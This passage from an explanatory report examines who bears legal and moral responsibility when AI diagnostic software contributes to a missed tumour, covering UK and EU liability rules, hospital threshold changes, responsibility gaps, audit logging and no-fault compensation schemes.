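The guidance is stricter on clinicians. It says they should "always" check the results of an AI process before making a clinical decision. The parties to a claim may dispute whether the clinician relied on the AI appropriately, whether staff used it in line with guidance, training and regulatory approval, and whether anyone disregarded its known limitations. Only the first of these questions is mainly about the clinician's own judgement. The hospital has to provide the training, and a radiologist learns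 of the limitations only if the developer discloses them and the hospital passes them on.

NHS Resolution advises organisations to log their AI contracts and permitted uses, and to record which tool and version was in use at any given time. The hospital should have these records anyway, because it cannot claim compensation from the developer for a fault in version 3, for example, unless it can show that it was running version 3.

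### How European Union law divides the duties

The European Union divides duties by role more explicitly than the United Kingdom. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product, including AI that a hospital uses over the internet. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Software sold earlier generally stays under the 1985 directive, which did not settle whether software was a product. A hospital that bought its X-ray tool in 2025 may therefore work under different liability rules from one that bought a similar tool in 2027.

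Under the revised directive, a manufacturer is strictly liable if its product is defective, meaning that it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. A court can consider the instructions, the foreseeable uses and the product's ability to keep learning. Cognizant notes that drug and device companies that build AI into devices, apps or patient support programmes also count as manufacturers. The directive closely matches the principle of dividing responsibility by control in how it treats updates. A manufacturer can remain liable for a defect that a later update introduces, or that it failed to correct with a necessary safety update, as long as the updates were under its control.

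Two of its rules would matter to the patient with the missed tumour. A manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person, so a licence that left the final decision to doctors would not by itself defeat her claim. The manufacturer's liability to her also stays the same if someone else contributed to the harm. If the software was defective and the radiologist carelessly missed the same tumour, she could still claim the full amount from the manufacturer, without waiting for it to resolve any dispute with the hospital over how to share the cost.

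Member states have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and some differences between their laws will remain. For example, a manufacturer is normally not liable under the directive for a defect that nobody could have discovered at the time, but countries can remove that defence under certain conditions. Developers that sell across Europe will therefore need to check each country's law.

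The directive does not make hospitals or clinicians strictly liable for using a defective tool, so claims against them still depend mostly on national negligence law. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have harmonised parts of those claims, including access to evidence about high-risk AI and some help for claimants in proving causation. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The EU therefore has common rules on manufacturers' liability, but a patient's claim against a hospital may differ considerably between, for example, France and Poland.

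The EU's AI Act imposes duties that apply before anyone is harmed. Most diagnostic software that needs outside approval as a medical device counts as high-risk. The "provider", which in this law means the developer, has to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively, including by staying aware of automation bias. The hospital is usually the deployer. Cognizant lists its main duties:

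- Use the system according to the provider's instructions.
- Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.
- Monitor how the system works and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.
- Inform the provider and the authorities immediately after identifying a serious incident.

These duties give a radiologist some of what she needs to take responsibility for her own part. A hospital could not meet them by naming her as the overseer if she lacked training in the software or the authority to reject its output. But a doctor who buys a tool for her own practice may be the deployer, and would then have duties designed largely for organisations. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short, because a missed tumour may be discovered later. A hospital would be wise to keep the logs as long as it keeps the film.

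The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force in July 2026, delayed the AI Act's oversight duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. For some software that the Act lists separately, including emergency triage tools, the duties start earlier, on 2 December 2027. For about 20 months, a manufacturer may therefore be strictly liable under the new directive for a tool whose deployers do not yet have the Act's oversight duties. Medical device law still applies during that time, and hospitals can already put the same duties into their contracts and policies.

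### When a hospital changes the threshold

Control often overlaps. Suppose the chest X-ray software gives each region of a film a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and marks any region that scores 30 or more. In the developer's tests at this threshold, the software marked 90 of every 100 visible tumours, but also put a false mark on 150 of every 1,000 clear films. Radiologists complain about the false marks, so the hospital raises the threshold to 50. The software now marks 80 of every 100 tumours and 60 of every 1,000 clear films. A patient's tumour scores 40, the software marks nothing, and the radiologist misses it.

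The developer built the setting and the hospital changed it, so both had some control. Their responsibilities depend mainly on the information that came with the setting. If the developer published the test results for both thresholds, the hospital knowingly accepted ten more misses per 100 tumours and would have to explain why. It might have a good reason, because a radiologist who sees fewer false marks may pay more attention to the remaining ones, but it should have tested this on its own films. The Pillay Framework calls for mandatory revalidation after material updates or changes in workflow, and a new threshold could easily count as such a change.

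If the developer supplied the setting without figures on its effect, it left the hospital to guess at something the developer could have measured, and it should be responsible for a large part of the result. The hospital would still have to explain why it changed a safety setting without asking for figures or testing the change on past films. A developer that could not measure the effect of a setting should probably have locked it.

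The radiologist's share of the responsibility depends on what the hospital told her. If she knew the threshold had gone up, she had reason to rely less on an unmarked film. If nobody told her, she may have kept trusting it as much as before. She is responsible for reading the film in both cases, but in the second the hospital is responsible for leaving her with a mistaken idea of what "no marks" meant.

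The software would not have marked a different tumour with a score of 20 at either threshold. The hospital's change would not have affected the output for that patient, even if the change was careless. Lawyers for both the hospital and the developer would want to know the score.

European law partly accounts for such changes. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it into service can become liable as its manufacturer, and the AI Act treats a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system as its provider. Moving a threshold within a range the developer offered would probably not count as a substantial modification, because the developer foresaw it, but retraining the software on the hospital's own films might. A hospital that retrains a tool to work better for its patients could therefore take on a manufacturer's liability.

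The principle does not set each party's percentage share of responsibility. If the developer and the hospital could each have prevented the miss, a court might make each liable to the patient for the whole sum and let them divide it afterwards. The contract can prevent some disputes by specifying who must test a new setting, who must approve it and how soon the radiologists must be told about it.

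## Tracing a wrong output and compensating the patient

A hospital can send a patient home with an undiagnosed tumour even if its contracts cover every duty and each party performs its own. An investigator may then find that the AI output was wrong and the patient was injured, but that no one was at fault.

A wrong output can be hard to trace to a fault, most simply because even sound software has a known error rate. Software that misses 10% of visible tumours will miss some even when it works exactly as its developer described, and the developer cannot tell in advance which patients will be affected. Many people also shape each result, and each contribution may be reasonable on its own. Finally, the software may contain no written rule that an investigator could read and find mistaken.

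### The responsibility gap

Philosophers call it a "responsibility gap" when a machine causes harm that nobody can fairly be held responsible for. Matthias set out the original argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starting with ordinary objects. If someone uses a candle properly and burns down his house, we hold him responsible. If the candle explodes, we hold the manufacturer responsible, because the user had no reason to expect an explosion. Responsibility depends on control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between actions.

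A machine that keeps learning while in use changes its own rules, so after a while neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that neither has enough control to be responsible. He argued that society would have to either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or deal with the resulting gap in responsibility.

One of Matthias's examples was software that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy samples. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely but accepted more false alarms, which can cause healthy people great distress and expense. Matthias thought it would be unjust to hold the programmer responsible for a false alarm if users knew the software's limits beforehand, because no machine is free of error and the programmer had chosen the less dangerous kind. Nor could an expert check every result, since the software was intended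 for places without a senior pathologist.

The argument only partly fits the case of the missed tumour. Software such as qXR, which stayed the same throughout the English trial, does not change its rules between patients, and a radiologist also reads the film. But opacity is still a problem. Matthias pointed out that people can feed test cases to a neural network, a type of software that learns by adjusting many numerical weights, but cannot look up what it has learned. *It Is Not About AI, It’s About Humans* describes how this might undermine responsibility, because a doctor who does not know how software arrived at a cancer diagnosis may lack the knowledge and control that responsibility usually requires. This is less of a problem for a radiologist, who can look for the tumour herself.

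Matthias thought that a known error rate does not close the gap, because a statistic cannot rule out a particular error. The developer can foresee that the software will fail some patients, even though Matthias was right that it cannot foresee which ones. It can therefore decide whether to sell the software, what to tell hospitals and whether to set money aside. Foreseeing these failures does not make the developer culpable, just as a surgeon who warns of a 1% risk of infection and operates carefully is not to blame when an infection follows.

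*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* disputes the whole idea, arguing that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can accommodate new technology. One way to develop this reply is to separate blame from accountability. Even if nobody deserves blame for the missed tumour, the radiologist still owes it to the patient to explain how she read the film, the hospital to explain why it accepted a 10% miss rate, and the developer to look for a pattern in the misses.

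The reply does not cover compensation. Negligence law makes compensation depend on fault, so if nobody is at fault, the patient with the missed tumour may have to bear the cost alone. Matthias noted that when an accident is nobody's fault, society often shares the cost through taxes and insurance.

### Fifty missed tumours

A hypothetical example shows why a patient may be unable to prove what harmed her. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a tumour visible on a chest X-ray. A radiologist working alone misses 200 of the tumours. The software misses 100, and the radiologist accepts all 900 of its correct findings.

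The result then depends on how she reads the other 100 films. If the missing marks did not affect her, she would miss 20 of these tumours, her usual one in five. But she misses 50 because the unmarked films falsely reassure her, as the experiments on automation bias suggest can happen.

| Tumours missed | Radiologist alone | With software, no false reassurance | With software and false reassurance |
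|---|---|---|---|
| Among the 900 the software finds | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| Among the 100 the software misses | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 200 | 20 | 50 |

The software is worth having. With it, the radiologist finds 180 tumours she would have missed alone and misses 30 she would have found. A hospital that rejected the software to protect those 30 patients would miss 150 more tumours overall.

Of the 50 missed tumours, the radiologist missed 30 because of false reassurance and would have missed the other 20 anyway. No patient can show which group she is in, because all 50 have the same evidence: a film that shows the tumour but has no marks, and a normal report. For each of them, the chance that false reassurance caused the miss is 60%.

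A court that asks only what is more likely than not could accept this part of all 50 claims, and would be wrong about 20 of them. If false reassurance had raised the total to only 35 misses, the chance would be 15 in 35, or 43%, and the court would reject all 35 claims, including 15 that were justified. Courts are often reluctant to decide a case on statistics alone, and few hospitals would have figures this complete.

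A patient who proved that false reassurance caused the miss would usually still have to prove negligence, and adopting software that reduces missed tumours by three-quarters is hardly careless. The 30 patients have a good moral claim to compensation, even if they have no legal one, because a policy that was right for patients as a group left them worse off.

### Finding the cause

Sometimes there is a fault to find. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 patients have lung scars from old tuberculosis, and that the software misses 60 of their tumours (30%) but only 40 of the other 800 (5%). The developer may have trained it on too few scarred lungs. An investigator could not tell this from one film, and would need results for each group of patients, as well as records of where the training films came from and what the developer did to them. *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (Bagave,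 Westberg and colleagues, 2025) lists such records, known as data provenance, among the methods that can support accountability. The evidence would be stronger still if the software missed fewer tumours after the developer added more films of scarred lungs.

A changed threshold is easier to identify if the hospital can find the tumour's score and the threshold in force that day. Some software might return only the marks, so the hospital should ask the developer to save the scores of unmarked regions too. If the change doubles the software's misses from 100 to 200, and the radiologist still misses half the tumours on unmarked films, the number of tumours missed by both doubles from 50 to 100.

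If the radiologist rushed, she might miss 70 of the 100 tumours the software misses, instead of 50. The investigator would look at how long she had the film open and how many films she reported in that session. A short reading time does not prove haste, because an experienced radiologist can read some films quickly. Colleagues should therefore re-read the film among many others, without knowing which patient later turned out to have cancer. If most of them spot the tumour, haste becomes more plausible. The investigator would still have to find out who set the workload.

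Other causes leave different evidence. *High-reward, high-risk technologies?* discusses coding errors, misuse and altered images, including pixel changes too small for people to see that can mislead a neural network. To check for an altered image, the investigator needs the exact file that the software received.

Causes can also combine. A higher threshold may remove the mark from a film that a tired radiologist then reads too quickly. If either the old threshold or a careful reading would have prevented the miss, both the change and the haste contributed to it. If the investigator finds nothing unusual, the miss may be one of those expected from the published error rate.

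### What to record

Bagave and colleagues compare data loggers, which roboticists use to investigate failures, to the flight recorders in aircraft. For each chest X-ray, a hospital would need to keep:

- the version of the software and the threshold in force
- the exact image and any other information the software received
- the output, including the scores of unmarked regions, and what appeared on the radiologist's screen
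- the radiologist's first finding, before she saw the output, and her final report, each with the time

The last item could help sort the 50 patients into the two groups. If the radiologist first recorded a suspicious shadow and then deleted it when the software marked nothing, the patient almost certainly belongs to the group of 30. If the first finding was also normal, she more likely belongs to the group of 20, though the radiologist may have read the film less carefully knowing that the software would check it too.

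According to Bagave and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to record events that help identify risks and substantial modifications. This requirement does not clearly cover a radiologist's first finding, so the hospital must arrange to save it. The hospital should also decide who may see the reading times and for what purpose. Radiologists who expect managers to use the times to demand faster work may leave films open just to improve their figures.

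### A design that reviewers can replay

The reasons a language model gives for its advice may leave out the evidence that led to it. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, tried to avoid this problem with Decision2Care, a system that makes its decisions without writing text. At each step, a model gives a probability for every option on a list, such as each possible diagnosis. A separate program then follows fixed rules, such as ordering a particular blood test if the model gives at least a 0.5 probability that the patient needs it.

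Decision2Care saves each question, the patient information available at that point, the probabilities and the rule. A reviewer can return to any step, remove a test result and ask the question again. The system takes about two seconds per case, compared with more than 90 seconds for the language-model systems in the study, so reviewers could do this routinely.

Bao and colleagues tested Decision2Care on the records of 546 past emergency admissions, covering 12 diseases. It got the diagnosis right in 86.5% of cases on average, while a language-model system scored between 86.1% and 91.7%, depending on the model. In one run, Decision2Care's confidence in 269 diagnoses was high enough that it did not refer them to a clinician, and 265 were correct.

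The researchers traced each of the four confident errors to a single imaging report that had sharply raised the system's confidence. In one case, the report described the findings as "compatible with acute cholecystitis", an inflammation of the gallbladder. The system adopted that diagnosis without ordering the blood test for pancreatic enzymes, but the hospital had recorded pancreatitis. When the researchers added the test result, the diagnosis stayed wrong, but the system's confidence fell far enough for it to refer the case to a clinician. In the other three cases, removing the imaging report corrected the error.

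This kind of record helps a reviewer find the information behind an error, but not necessarily the person responsible for it. In the pancreatitis case, the radiologist's wording, the system's reliance on it and the missing blood test may all have contributed. The record also cannot show why the imaging report carried so much weight, because the model that produces the probabilities is opaque.

The study used past cases with known diagnoses, so it did not test whether clinicians would use the record well or whether patients would benefit. Accuracy varied from 85.9% to 87.0% between runs, so the system did not always give the same patient the same diagnosis. Hospitals should therefore save the original output rather than rely on reproducing it.

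### What incident reports add

A log records what the software returned, but nobody reading it that day can tell that a "clear" result was wrong. The error may emerge only months later, when another doctor, possibly at a different hospital, finds a tumour that the software missed. Someone then has to report the error so that the first hospital can find the old record and the developer can look for similar cases.

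Bagave and colleagues note that the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines call for outside parties to be able to report harmful effects of AI. For a missed tumour, those parties could include the patient, her family doctor and the hospital that made the diagnosis.

Radiologists can also report near misses, where they find a tumour that the software did not mark. In the invented example, the software misses 100 tumours and the radiologist catches 50 of them. If she reports those 50, the hospital can learn of half of the software's misses without waiting for patients to become ill.

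A hospital cannot work out an error rate from incident reports alone. Twelve reports in a month may mean the software has become worse or staff have become better at reporting. Reports also tend to over-represent false marks, because radiologists notice them immediately. The hospital needs to use the log to count how many films the software read, and to re-read films regularly to find errors nobody reported.

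Fear of blame can discourage reporting. Bagave and colleagues favour joint accountability partly to avoid scapegoating, and *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome. A radiologist who does not expect blame for an unavoidable miss might have less reason to keep quiet about it, but she may still do so if her report could help a patient sue her.

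### Compensation without proof of fault

No-fault compensation pays injured patients without requiring proof that anyone was negligent. In the guidance that ITU reissued, WHO's experts considered it because fault is hard to assign when algorithms keep changing. They noted that people injured by vaccines can sometimes receive it. The comparison fits because a vaccine can also protect most people but harm a few without anyone being careless.

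New Zealand uses no-fault compensation for medical injuries. The government funds the payments, and injured patients give up the right to sue for damages except in rare cases of reckless conduct. Under a scheme like this, a patient with a missed tumour would not have to prove that the radiologist, the hospital or the developer had been careless, but she would probably still have to show that the delay had made her worse off.

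The WHO experts also outlined, without recommending, a system in which AI developers or the companies that finance them would have to buy insurance that pays for injuries or contribute to an insurance fund. A separate fund would compensate patients whose injuries did not trigger an insurance payment. The experts proposed that WHO examine whether no-fault funds are suitable for injuries from medical AI, and how to raise the money.

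A fund only for AI injuries would have trouble deciding who qualifies. If it paid only when the software had caused the miss, each of the 50 patients would have to prove that she was one of the 30, and she lacks that proof. If it paid all 50, it would include 20 whose tumours the radiologist would have missed anyway. A patient at a hospital without AI would receive nothing for the same kind of miss unless she could prove negligence. A general scheme like New Zealand's is fairer because it does not depend on whether software was involved, but most countries would have to change their laws much more to adopt one.

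### Cost, deterrence and accountability

Critics can object that no-fault compensation would cost too much because more patients would qualify. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the 1,000 tumours occur among 200,000 chest X-rays and a fund pays each of the 50 patients an average of £40,000. The total is £2 million, or £10 per X-ray. Under negligence law, perhaps only a handful of the 50 would receive anything, so the fund would probably pay out more than negligence claims would.

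Some of this money would come from savings on lawyers and expert witnesses, since nobody would have to argue about fault. A government could also limit payments or exclude minor injuries, although patients would then bear more of the cost. Whether a fund would cost more than litigation depends on how many injured patients sue and how much of the money goes to lawyers, both of which differ between countries. Poorer countries may struggle to pay for a fund.

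Another objection is that a fund would weaken deterrence. Smith and colleagues warn that a company may knowingly sell a faulty product if paying for lawsuits is more profitable than fixing the fault, and that selling an imperfect system is even more profitable if the company cannot be held liable. If taxpayers paid all the compensation, the developer's only financial reason to reduce its system's misses would be to attract customers.

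But negligence law deters little if none of the 50 patients can prove her case. WHO's experts similarly said that liability is unlikely to deter developers in poorer countries, where many injured people cannot get to court. A levy based on measured errors could deter more. If a new version of the software halved its misses to 50, and the radiologist still missed half of those tumours, the fund would pay 25 patients and the cost would fall to £5 per X-ray. The developer would have a reason to improve software that already met the legal standard.

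The levy would have to reflect what each party controls, or the developer would pay for rushed readings and the hospital for poor training data. It would also give both a reason to hide errors, so independent radiologists should count them. The fund should be able to recover its payments from a company that concealed a known fault.

The objection about lost accountability is harder to answer with money. *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* describes focus groups in which patients wanted an identifiable person to be accountable for medical decisions. "There has to be a physician behind it," one said. Such a patient could be paid from a fund without learning who read the film or why nobody found the tumour.

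The fund should therefore require the hospital to give her an explanation based on the log and tell her what it will change. The fund would also need the power to demand the developer's test results, as a court often can. Medical regulators could still act against a careless radiologist, and device regulators against unsafe software, because neither depends on the patient suing.

Some patients would be worse off under a scheme like New Zealand's. For example, a patient whose doctor was clearly negligent, but not reckless, might have won more in court. A country could let patients choose between the fund and a lawsuit, but those with the best evidence would then tend to sue, and the country would have to pay for both the fund and the courts.
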